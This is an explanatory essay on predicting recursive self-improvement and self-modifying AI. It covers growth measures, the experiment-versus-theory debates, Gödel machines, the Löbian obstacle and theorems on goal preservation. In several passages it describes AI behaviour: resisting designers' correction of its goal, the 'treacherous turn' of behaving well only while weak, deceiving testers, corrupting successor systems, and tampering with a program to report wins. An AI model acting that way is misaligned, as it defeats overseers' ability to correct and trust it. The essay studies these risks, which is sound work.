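# Can the study of increasingly capable AI systems predict how self-modifying AI will behave?

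## What self-modifying AI is and what one would want to predict

Self-modifying AI changes its own code, tools, training or weights (the numbers that store what a model learned in training) in ways that affect its later behaviour. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI improves AI, and each gain adds to the ability to make further gains. Examples would include a single program that keeps rewriting itself and a company whose AI models help to build the next models.

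Recursive self-improvement (RSI) could make AI progress much faster. It also involves AI systems doing part of the work of building other AI systems, so faults in earlier systems may pass to later ones. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about the course of this process by testing increasingly capable systems, and how much they must work out from theory.

### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea long before the technology existed. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design still better machines. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would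 therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good moves quickly from "better machines" to "explosion". The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out the repetition that Good left implicit, in which one system creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. Whether progress accelerates depends on the size and timing of the steps. If each improvement leads to another half its size, the gains add up to twice the first one, and progress stops there. If each leads to one just as large, progress continues at a steady pace. It accelerates only if the steps grow or come more quickly. Good's definition does not settle which of these holds. The philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis". It holds that an increase in intelligence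 always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham (2026) quotes it in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, along with some thirty other attempts to define the subject.

Good expected the first machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of today's AI models. He declined to guess how later machines, made by other machines, would work, asking, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

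### Three processes that share a name

The early literature mostly pictured a single program modifying itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the risks of advanced AI, called such a program a "seed AI", built from the start to understand and modify itself. Small working examples now exist. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) mentions the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system from Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues that rewrites its own code. The article mainly covers a November 2026 preprint from six American universities, in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly and got better at mathematics problems. Nobody had replicated this result when the article appeared. The self-modification was also not recursive, because every session started again from the original weights and no gain built on an earlier one.

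Large AI companies instead mostly leave the existing model unchanged and use it to help people build a new one, by writing code, running experiments or suggesting ideas. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described an example in November 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI's researchers on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, the company's September model. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One researcher came up with the main idea alone but found that it worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

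Viewed more broadly, the whole company is what improves. Its models write code, monitor training runs and check one another's work. Staff get more done, better models arrive sooner, and those models help more. These gains can compound even if no model ever designs another from start to finish. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this the "prosaic" version of RSI in a passage that Cunningham quotes. Clark's "maximalist" version is a system smart enough to design its own successor autonomously.

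These processes produce very different evidence. A mid-sized model can edit its weights in a few hours on one graphics chip, and an experimenter can repeat this at will. OpenAI's two Astra models came out about two months apart. Each company has only one history to study, and outsiders see only the parts it chooses to publish.

Much of the argument over whether RSI "has started" comes from people using the term differently. In a July 2026 note, two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, found that everyone agrees RSI involves models' capabilities feeding back into the improvement of models. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, count any such feedback as RSI. Others use the term only for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. A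 third group requires full autonomy, as in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), where RSI means an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human involvement.

Whether RSI has begun therefore depends on the definition. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, defines RSI as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". By that definition, RSI has been happening in a minor way for years, since Ord cites a 2016 project that used AI to find better methods of training neural networks. By Anthropic's definition, it has not begun. Autonomy also doesn't determine how fast AI advances. A fully automated laboratory might progress slowly if it were short of computing power, while people directing very capable models might progress quickly.

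METR's researchers responded by dropping RSI as a technical term. Instead, they ask about feedback strength, meaning how much a given gain in AI capability raises the rate of further gains. They also ask whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up through feedback alone, without more computing power or more human researchers. Ord keeps the term but broadens it to cover loops where humans do anything from nearly all of the work to none of it, whether progress explodes or fizzles out. The broad definition is safer for prediction because it leaves open how the process ends.

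By late 2026, AI systems do only part of the work of improving AI. OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's investigators found human researchers still in control at Anthropic and using the models mainly as assistants. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026), a paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, notes that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

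### The growth question

One would want to predict how the pace of progress will change as AI does more of the research. It may rise for a while and then fall, because the remaining problems get harder faster than the models get better at solving them. It may settle at some multiple of the old pace, or the acceleration may sustain itself.

A bottleneck is an input that AI labour cannot replace and that therefore limits the whole process. The METR researchers list data, experiments, and computing power for training and running models as possible bottlenecks. An acceleration might also fade because the gains are specific to algorithms or to research work. The researchers do not find the evidence for any of these possibilities overwhelming, and they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". They are least sure how much improvements in models' capabilities would speed up algorithmic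 progress, the discovery of methods that get more out of the same computing power.

Anthropic's models already produce so much code that human review of it has become a bottleneck. Favaro and Clark connect this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If models did four-fifths of a company's work instantly and people did the remaining fifth at their old speed, the company would move five times as fast as before, and improving the models' share could not make it any faster. The growth question therefore depends largely on whether models can take over the last fifth too. Favaro and Clark think they might, since "research taste", the judgement of which problems are worth working on, could be one more skill that models lack for a time and then acquire. But they also allow that more computing power and data might never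 produce research taste.

These futures are hard to tell apart from early measurements. Ord explains that an S-curve, which eventually levels off, at first follows an exponential very closely because the term that later flattens it starts out very small. A fast loop would also produce larger jumps in capability from one release to the next. Ord worries that such jumps would take away society's chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems. They would also leave fewer data points for fitting a curve.

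### The preservation question

Even if the pace were known, it would still be unclear what sort of system would result. The preservation question is which goals, behaviours and safeguards survive each change. A goal here is whatever a system's choices tend to bring about. Behaviours include habits such as refusing to help with a cyberattack. Safeguards can sit outside the system, like a rule that a person must approve every self-made model. The weight-editing researchers call for this rule in their preprint, according to The Rio Times.

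Good's condition that the machine be docile reflects an early form of the same worry. If machines design later machines, each one has to be docile and pass its docility on to the next. If a property has a 99% chance of surviving each modification, independently of the others, and nobody restores it once it is lost, the chance that it survives fifty modifications is about 60%. Real systems may not behave this way, since developers test and correct each version, and a model whose goals include keeping a property might act to protect it. But a test of one generation is weak evidence about the fiftieth unless we know something about how the errors add up.

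AI systems could lose a property from one generation to the next in several ways. Favaro and Clark think that the rare misalignment in present models (behaviour at odds with what their developers intended) could compound as models build their successors, growing more frequent and less well understood. They also describe a better outcome, in which the models are aligned and capable enough to find solutions people have missed, or wise enough to halt development if they find none. Ord adds that a single unaligned AI inside the loop could deliberately corrupt all the systems after it. A research agent inside a laboratory has access to the laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, and Sarma and colleagues warn that an outsider who compromised that agent could subtly influence later AI systems.

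The two questions are separate, because a loop that stalled after a few rounds could still have lost a safeguard along the way, and a fast one could in principle preserve everything its developers cared about. They are connected in practice because a faster loop leaves less time to check each generation before it starts work on the next.

### What prediction from observation requires

Answering either question by observation requires a quantity to measure, a pattern in that quantity across increasingly capable systems, and a reason to think the pattern will continue.

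Growth can be measured in many ways. The most basic measure is the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. In SWE-bench, for instance, a model is given a real software project and bug report, and has to write a fix that passes the project's tests. Anthropic reports that scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Once scores are that high, a benchmark is of little use for tracking further progress, because the best models all score about the same.

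A time horizon has no such fixed maximum. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person, not by how long the model runs. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about twelve hours in early 2026, which means that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person twelve hours. Measuring a horizon still requires tasks that are long enough. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, it could say only that the horizon was "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what its tasks could measure.

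A capability index statistically combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. If one model has been tested mostly on easy benchmarks and another mostly on hard ones, their percentage scores are hard to compare directly, so an index puts both models on a common scale. The research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has its own version, which The Indian Express calls AECI.

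All of these describe the model itself, whereas uplift is the factor by which AI assistance raises the output of a researcher, a team or a company. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Bottlenecks like code review can also make the uplift for the company smaller than the uplift for each person.

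What counts as the measured system also matters. A language model on its own only produces text. The code, prompts and tools around it, together called its scaffold, turn it into an agent that can act. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, describes ELITE, a system that can modify its own scaffold. ELITE's score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming, rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. The underlying model stayed the same, so a trend line that treated the rise as progress in the model would be wrong.

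To measure goal preservation, one might test how often each version of a model breaks a given rule in the same set of tests. This is harder to do well than measuring programming ability, where a benchmark can check whether the program runs, because a system that behaves well in tests may have kept its goal or only its behaviour.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed ninety-minute tasks a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve-hour tasks a year after that. It puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. A forty-hour working week is a little under two doublings from twelve hours, or about seven months at that rate. Anthropic expects models to manage tasks of several weeks in 2027 if the trend holds.

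The third requirement concerns that "if". A trend in time horizons has particular causes, such as growing computing power and the work of human researchers, and it supports a forecast only while those causes operate in much the same way. RSI changes those causes. It might steepen the curve, or a bottleneck might flatten it, and we can't tell which from the earlier points alone.

Companies already act on forecasts of this kind. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of capability progress. On 10 November 2026, the company told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, in the safety documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that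 the model did not meet the threshold, and had called this judgement uncertain. As Zinner points out, the two statements are compatible, because the filing concerns Anthropic's future progress and the safety documentation concerns one existing model.

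## The dispute over learning from experiments or from theory

Researchers were arguing about how to predict self-improving AI long before companies measured time horizons or uplift. Some expected to learn by building systems, studying them and then building slightly better ones. Others thought this would fail at the first system powerful enough to be dangerous, so people needed a theory before building it. Much of the argument took place around the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

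### Goertzel's case for building first

Ben Goertzel was building an open-source AI system called OpenCog, and had once held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute. By 2010 some of the institute's supporters were telling him that OpenCog would kill everyone if it worked. He answered them in a blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010), which IEET, a technology think tank, reprinted.

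Goertzel had never seen the supporters' argument stated clearly, so he reconstructed it. In his reconstruction, they held that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. They also thought human values so fragile that an AI with roughly human values would soon lose most of its respect for them. Once AI reached a certain level, they considered it fairly likely that a system would improve itself enormously in a "hard takeoff" that people would have little hope of stopping. Unless its designers had proved beforehand that it would stay friendly, such a system would probably not respect humanity's right to exist. On these premises, anyone who built advanced AI without a safety proof would probably destroy the human race.

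Goertzel agreed that the conclusion followed but rejected most of the premises. His own argument was roughly this:

- AI will approach the level at which a hard takeoff becomes possible somewhat gradually, and will very obviously match a highly intelligent human before it gets there.
- Experiments with the early systems will show which features of an AI lead to good or bad outcomes.
- Theory alone can't show this. Any powerful system that runs on a realistic amount of computing power will be partly unpredictable, and nobody knows how to turn "safety" into a precise mathematical goal.
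- People should therefore build early systems, study their thinking and their ethics, develop a theory from the results, and only then decide what to do about superhuman AI.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that progress will be gradual, because otherwise there would be no long series of harmless systems to study. Goertzel imagined such systems as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot maids. But he gave little evidence for the premise, and presented it mainly as his own judgement.

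Goertzel thought that once people had their theory, they might build a superhuman AI, pause development, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity and stop dangerous technologies. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks.) Yet he wrote in the same post that humanity would never voluntarily halt technological progress. If he was right, people might learn that the next system was dangerous and build it anyway.

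Goertzel defended the post two years later in a written exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director (*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Muehlhauser conceded that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for the institute's position, at least not to his satisfaction. Goertzel said that the point about random minds was irrelevant because nobody was proposing to build one. He wanted to build a mind with a roughly human-like architecture and friendly-looking goals, then raise and teach it somewhat as parents raise a child.

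In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) discussed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. Goertzel replied that the important question is which combinations are likely in practice. He expected intelligence and goals to be closely linked, so that a superintelligence would be very unlikely to devote itself to something as pointless as calculating the digits of pi. Muehlhauser couldn't see why a system would abandon a goal for being pointless. He argued that keeping its present goal helps a system achieve it, and that a very capable system would look for ways around any rules that got in the way.

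Observation could support Goertzel's claim, since researchers could check whether more capable systems tend to have more sensible goals. But they could check only the systems available, and Goertzel himself doubted that what people know about weaker minds applies to much more capable ones. He compared a person who describes a superhuman mind as an "optimizer" to a dog who thinks of humans as creatures that eat and mate. The dog is partly right but misses most of what humans do. If the comparison is fair, it also counts against a theory of superhuman AI that people develop by studying artificial toddlers.

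Goertzel ended the dialogue by saying that both sides had much stronger intuitions than arguments. He felt sure that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could rationally argue only that this seemed plausible.

### The case that there may be only one attempt

The best reply to Goertzel is that a system much more capable than its builders could stop them from fixing what they got wrong. For this reason, Yudkowsky (2013) wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that "we probably only get one chance" to build something smarter than people that also cares about what people value. Weaker systems can't stop their builders, so tests on them may not reveal that a stronger system would. (Bostrom later called one version of this problem the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well only while it is weak.) People would therefore have to know how to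 get the goals right before they built the first such system.

This argument depends mostly on the premise that people couldn't correct the system afterwards. If they could always switch it off and retrain it, they could learn from a bad goal as they would from any other bug.

Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, to illustrate the danger of experimenting without a theory. The important quantity was *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The reaction dies away when *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially when *k* is above 1. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. As his team slowly pulled out a control rod, the neutron level rose and levelled off several times. Before the last pull, Fermi correctly predicted that this time the level would keep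 climbing.

The reaction doubled every two minutes, and Fermi's team shut it down after 28 minutes. At a *k* of 1.0006, it grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same fourteen doublings would have taken less than two seconds. A team that knew only the past neutron levels would have had no reason to expect either the climb or its speed.

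The example also supports learning from experiments, because Fermi's calculation relied on measurements from smaller piles that could not sustain a reaction. Those measurements helped predict what would happen above the threshold for a sustained reaction because physicists already knew what to measure. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody understood AI well enough to make a prediction as exact as Fermi's. He also noted that uranium bricks don't push the control rod back out, whereas an AI might work around an obstacle its makers had put in its way. This second difference matters more for correcting mistakes than for predicting growth.

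A theory-first approach also has practical weaknesses. Yudkowsky expected that a careful project might require its AI to prove that each self-modification was correct before making it. That would delay the project and give less careful competitors an advantage, so this approach, like Goertzel's, depended on other people holding back. The AI would also need to be able to find these proofs, and MIRI's own work ran into a difficulty here called the Löbian obstacle.

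### Anthropic's experimental approach

Anthropic adopted a version of the experimental position as company strategy. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) starts from the claim that science rarely moves fast without close contact with the thing it studies. It argues that there are so many possible AI systems and ways for them to fail that someone working from theory alone would probably worry about the wrong ones. It gives the example of neural network researchers, who long assumed on theoretical grounds that training would get stuck in "local minima", settings that no small change improves but that are still far from the best. This turned out not to be much of a problem, while adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a network, came as a surprise.

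Anthropic also argues that the experiments need to involve the most capable models. Some safety methods work only on large models, and the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. But Anthropic acknowledges that building those models may speed up the technology the research is supposed to make safe.

MIRI and Anthropic therefore agree that weak systems may not show the worst problems, but they draw opposite conclusions. Anthropic's conclusion also requires that some models be capable enough to show a problem while people can still do something about it. The company doesn't claim to know this. It says that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists, and that signs of being in a pessimistic scenario may be "sudden and hard to spot".

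Anthropic has two approaches to this problem. One is to train traits such as deception into models too small to do harm, measure how the traits change with size, and use the results to anticipate when larger models might develop them unprompted. This can show what deception looks like and whether a given test detects it, but it is weaker evidence about when deception will arise naturally, because the researchers trained the models to deceive.

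The other is mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings to determine what it is computing. Anthropic thinks that telling a safe model from one that only appears safe in tests is nearly impossible by other methods and "merely very difficult" by this one. It would give researchers evidence about a model's goals that doesn't depend on the model's behavior. But in 2023 the company called the project "a big, risky bet".

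### What history can tell us

Besides running experiments or working from theory, one can look at how earlier processes of growth went. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this approach in late 2008, in a long series of blog posts on whether AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly. Hanson favoured the "outside view", which means basing a prediction on how similar cases turned out. On this view, someone who wants to know when they will finish their Christmas shopping should ask when they finished last year, since people who imagine the details of this year's shopping tend to be too optimistic.

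For AI, Hanson looked at the few occasions when growth had moved to a much faster rate, perhaps four in all: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about ten thousand years ago, and industry about two hundred years ago. From these he estimated that the next transition would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double in a week to a month, compared with roughly fifteen years today.

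Yudkowsky objected that this relied on past patterns after their causes had changed. He borrowed the point from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed a stable trade-off between unemployment and inflation, called the Phillips curve, while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank stopped restraining inflation in order to lower unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the curve shifted.

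Yudkowsky thought that trends in technology could shift in the same way. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers were themselves programs running on those computers, the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after it nine, then four and a half, and all the doublings together would never take more than 36 months. Yudkowsky used this example to argue that a forecast based on human researchers would be too low once the researchers got faster. He didn't take the schedule literally, since physical limits would intervene and researchers also need tools and experiments.

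Hanson replied that it's far too easy to invent new theories about things nobody has seen. Nobody directly measures the "difficulty" of improving a chip, for example, the way we can count its transistors. He wanted forecasters to use ideas that had already worked on familiar problems. Yudkowsky accepted that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, but he thought the outside view had a similar weakness, because people can't agree on what to compare AI with. The futurist Ray Kurzweil chose the steady growth of computing power, Hanson chose farming and industry, and one online commenter chose prophecies of a new world, none of which have come true.

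Yudkowsky also used history, but to test theories. He proposed that each side write down how it thinks effort turns into progress, work out what this implies about known cases such as computer chips or human evolution, and discard any theory that gets them wrong. For example, a theory that rules out an AI explosion because chips become too hard to improve must also explain how human engineers improved them exponentially. Hanson's forecast depends on AI resembling the earlier transitions, while Yudkowsky's method depends on finding causes that stay the same when AI does the research. Several theories might pass Yudkowsky's test, so it could narrow the range of forecasts without settling on one. Neither approach helps much in predicting whether a self-modifying AI would keep its goals, since the history of economic growth includes no machines that redesigned themselves.

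No advance in AI has ever set off an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky thought this made an explosion unlikely at any one advance but fairly likely at some point over the following decades. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way of estimating the chance of something that has never happened, shows how both can be true. After fifty advances without an explosion, the rule gives a 1 in 52 chance (about 2%) that the next one causes an explosion, and about a 50% chance that at least one of the next fifty does. These estimates assume that all the advances are alike, and systems that can do AI research may well be different.

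### Thought experiments alongside trends

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, took a position between the two camps in a 2022 series of essays called "More Is Different for AI". The name comes from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that a large enough change in quantity can produce something unexpected and different in kind. In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, Steinhardt (2022) applied this idea to machine learning, and expected that making systems larger would often be enough to give them abilities that nobody had intended.

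A smooth trend in test scores may give no hint of a new ability if nobody has written a test for it. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) suggested imagining future systems as another reference point for forecasts. In *ML systems will have weird failure modes* (2022), he then worked through one thought experiment in detail and argued that taking such exercises seriously often reveals future risks.

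The argument depends on the premise that scale brings changes in kind, which is itself a generalisation from experience. Hanson's complaint about untested ideas still applies, because a thought experiment can show that a failure is possible without showing that it is likely. But experimenters can also use thought experiments to decide what to test for, and the results show which of the imagined problems are real.

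### Whether change is gradual and errors are correctable

Most of this disagreement is over two factual questions, whether AI will become much more capable gradually enough for people to study it along the way, and whether people will be able to correct a serious error once they have seen it. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, a forum post from nearly a decade after Yudkowsky's report, says that if self-improvement is slow, safety researchers get many attempts and can fix failures as they find them, but if the first AGI quickly becomes a superintelligence, they need a complete solution beforehand. The post also describes a "few-shot" world, where self-improvement could be fast but containment works for a while, so researchers get a handful of experiments before some system escapes or a careless group builds one that does.

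Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed less about these facts than their conclusions suggest. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible and didn't know how to estimate the odds. Yudkowsky said that an AI might take years or seconds to reach superintelligence, and that he was very uncertain what signs of competence it would show along the way. They disagreed more about what to do while uncertain. Goertzel pointed out that people need much less confidence to try something than to stop others from trying it. That rule is sensible when people can learn from a failed attempt and try again, but much harder to defend if the first serious failure is permanent.

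"Gradual" also has to mean slow compared with the time people need to find and fix a problem. At the two-month pace of OpenAI's Astra releases, a fault that took six months to find and fix could pass into three later generations. A slower pace would help only if people could detect the fault. Capability could rise smoothly for years while a model's good behaviour in tests concealed a bad goal, and people would then need another way to find it, such as the interpretability methods that Anthropic hopes to develop.

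## What proofs about self-modifying programs settle

Yudkowsky imagined a careful project whose AI would have to prove each self-modification correct before making it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already worked out how such a program might run. His design belongs to a small body of mathematics about self-modifying programs. Its conclusions hold for any system that meets its assumptions, but finding out whether real systems meet them usually requires measurement.

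### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is better than leaving the code alone. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

The program starts with two parts. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the resources each operation uses, the program's own code, its goal, and whatever the designers know about the environment. The goal is a utility function, a formula that assigns a number to each outcome. Schmidhuber's main example is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

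Suppose the proof searcher contains a slow subroutine, and another subroutine would do the same job in half the time. The rewrite would go like this:

1. The searcher writes a short program, called *switchprog*, that would swap the slow subroutine for the fast one.
2. It looks for a proof that running *switchprog* at a stated moment gives higher expected utility than not running it. It doesn't have to calculate either utility, only to show which is larger. Here it might show that the swap takes far less time than it will save.
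3. Once the searcher has a proof, a checking routine confirms that the last line has the right form and that there is still time to act before the stated moment.
4. The routine changes a single bit from 0 to 1 and hands control to *switchprog*, which makes the swap.

*Switchprog* could also replace the whole proof searcher, including the rule that demands proofs, if the machine could prove that this was worthwhile.

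Before such a machine rewrites itself, it must prove that switching now is better than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes continuing to search, so the proof already takes into account any larger improvement the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber's main theorem is that every rewrite the machine makes is optimal in this sense, as long as its axioms are consistent. The axioms also need to be true, because if they describe the environment wrongly, the machine might prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

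The machine also has to ignore any improvement it can't prove. Gödel showed that every consistent proof system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may never make some good rewrites. Schmidhuber didn't think this should worry us, because if no proof exists, people can't do much either. That reasoning seems hasty, since engineers routinely adopt improvements that they have tested but not proved.

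Finding the proofs could also take an extremely long time. The searcher tries out many small proof-writing programs and gives longer ones a smaller share of its time. Schmidhuber proved that the searcher takes at most a constant factor longer than the best of these programs would alone, however hard the problem gets. But that factor can be enormous, around 10²⁰ if the best program is a string of twenty instructions from a set of ten.

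### The Löbian obstacle

A program could replace a subroutine with a faster one that does the same job or, more ambitiously, create a successor that finds and acts on proofs its parent never could. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) asked whether an agent could approve such a successor. An agent "tiles" if it builds a successor that shares its important properties, that successor builds another, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor.

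Consider an agent A that takes an action only if it can prove, in a proof system T, that the action is safe. It is thinking of building B, which follows the same rule and uses the same T but searches much faster. B's standards are exactly A's own, so A ought to be able to approve it. The argument fails as follows:

1. A knows that B will take an action only if T proves the action safe.
2. A can't check B's actions one by one, since B will find actions that A hasn't thought of. It needs a general principle: if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
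3. A accepts only what T proves, so it has to prove this principle in T.
4. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. Write □X for "T proves X". Löb showed that if T proves □X → X, then T also proves X.
5. The principle covers every action, including harmful ones. If T proved it, T would also prove that every action is safe, and A's rule would permit anything.

The same reasoning applies to any statement X. If X is "0 = 1", then □X → X means that T never proves 0 = 1, and so that T is consistent. Gödel had already shown that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

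B may be safe, and an outside mathematician may have good reason to think so, but A can't prove it from within its own proof system. One remedy is to give A a stronger system, made of T plus an axiom stating that whatever T proves is true. A can then approve a B that uses T, but B can't approve a successor that also uses T. An agent that started with fifty such axioms, each stating that whatever the system below it proves is true, could approve a chain of fifty successors. Each successor would have a weaker proof system than its parent, even though the agent is supposed to be improving itself.

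In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares took up the wider problem of how an agent can reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. The name refers to Vernor Vinge, a novelist who found that he couldn't write convincingly about characters much smarter than he was. If an agent could predict each of its successor's choices, it would have little need of the successor, so it has to reason about how the successor chooses. Fallenstein and Soares presented this as a research problem and didn't claim a general solution.

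A more recent remedy is to stop requiring certainty. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can think its successor is very likely to be right without proving that it always is. Armstrong didn't show that these agents would preserve their properties. *Understanding Trust* sketches some results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

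The obstacle therefore limits one kind of guarantee but not self-improvement itself. Today's AI companies don't ask a model for a proof before they train the next one, so Löb's theorem can't slow them down or give them grounds for reassurance.

### When an agent would change its own goal

An agent that can foresee the effects of changing itself might still choose to change its goal. Muehlhauser had argued against Goertzel that it wouldn't, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal it keeps. Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned this argument into theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that it holds for only some agents.

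In one thought experiment, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its goal with one that gives the maximum score of 1 whatever happens on the board. Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment. If it values each moment at 90% of the one before, its highest possible total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which comes to 10. Typing the command guarantees that total, so playing chess well cannot score higher. Everitt and colleagues prove that changing the goal is always an optimal choice for such an agent. In the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score.

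An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present goal but assumes that modifying itself won't change how it chooses actions. Because the command to modify itself seems to make no difference, the agent might type it by accident.

A "realistic" agent also uses its present goal, but considers how the change would affect its later choices. It foresees that its future self would stop trying to win, so it leaves the goal alone. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts out choosing optimally, every version it turns itself into will also choose optimally by the original goal, at least in situations that actually come up. Bill Hibbard had shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent would keep its goal if it changed itself only for a definite gain. The proof by Everitt and colleagues doesn't require that condition, so the agent may make changes that gain nothing,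 but these will be harmless.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do and never miscalculates, so it doesn't cover accidental errors that might build up over many generations. It also doesn't cover an agent that keeps its goal but tampers with the chess program to make it report wins.

Even where the theorem applies, the agent preserves a bad goal as firmly as a good one. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist designers who tried to correct a mistake in its original goal. If the designers meant it to learn its goal gradually, it might modify itself to stop learning. This makes Yudkowsky's worry about having only one chance more serious.

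Nobody can tell from the theorems which kind of agent a trained model most resembles, or whether it resembles any of them. That has to be tested with experiments on whether goals survive modification.

### Testing changes instead of proving them

Schmidhuber later joined Steunebrink and Thórisson in arguing against relying on proofs (*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, 2016). Their first objection is that a proof about the real world rests on assumptions that will always be incomplete and partly wrong, so it stops applying once the system meets something its designers didn't foresee. The second is that systems that rely on proofs run into the Löbian obstacle. The third is that finding a provably good change takes either extraordinary foresight from the designers or a search too long to be practical.

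They propose a system that makes many small, reversible changes and keeps the ones that work. Its knowledge consists of tiny pieces called granules. When one of its predictions fails, it adds new granules that might explain why. At first it uses a new granule only to make predictions, which it compares with what happens. The granule can influence the system's actions only after its predictions have been accurate, and the system deletes granules that do badly.

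For this approach, Steunebrink and colleagues assume that the world contains regularities to learn and is "not too deceptive and adversarial", especially while the system is young and has a teacher. They also want people to be able to revise the system's goals as it grows, so the part that generates its subgoals has to be off limits to it. But they admit that careful programming can't rule out more sophisticated ways for the system to get around the goals people give it, such as operating on its own hardware. People would therefore have to test it regularly, under increasing pressure, before it became too powerful or learned to deceive them.

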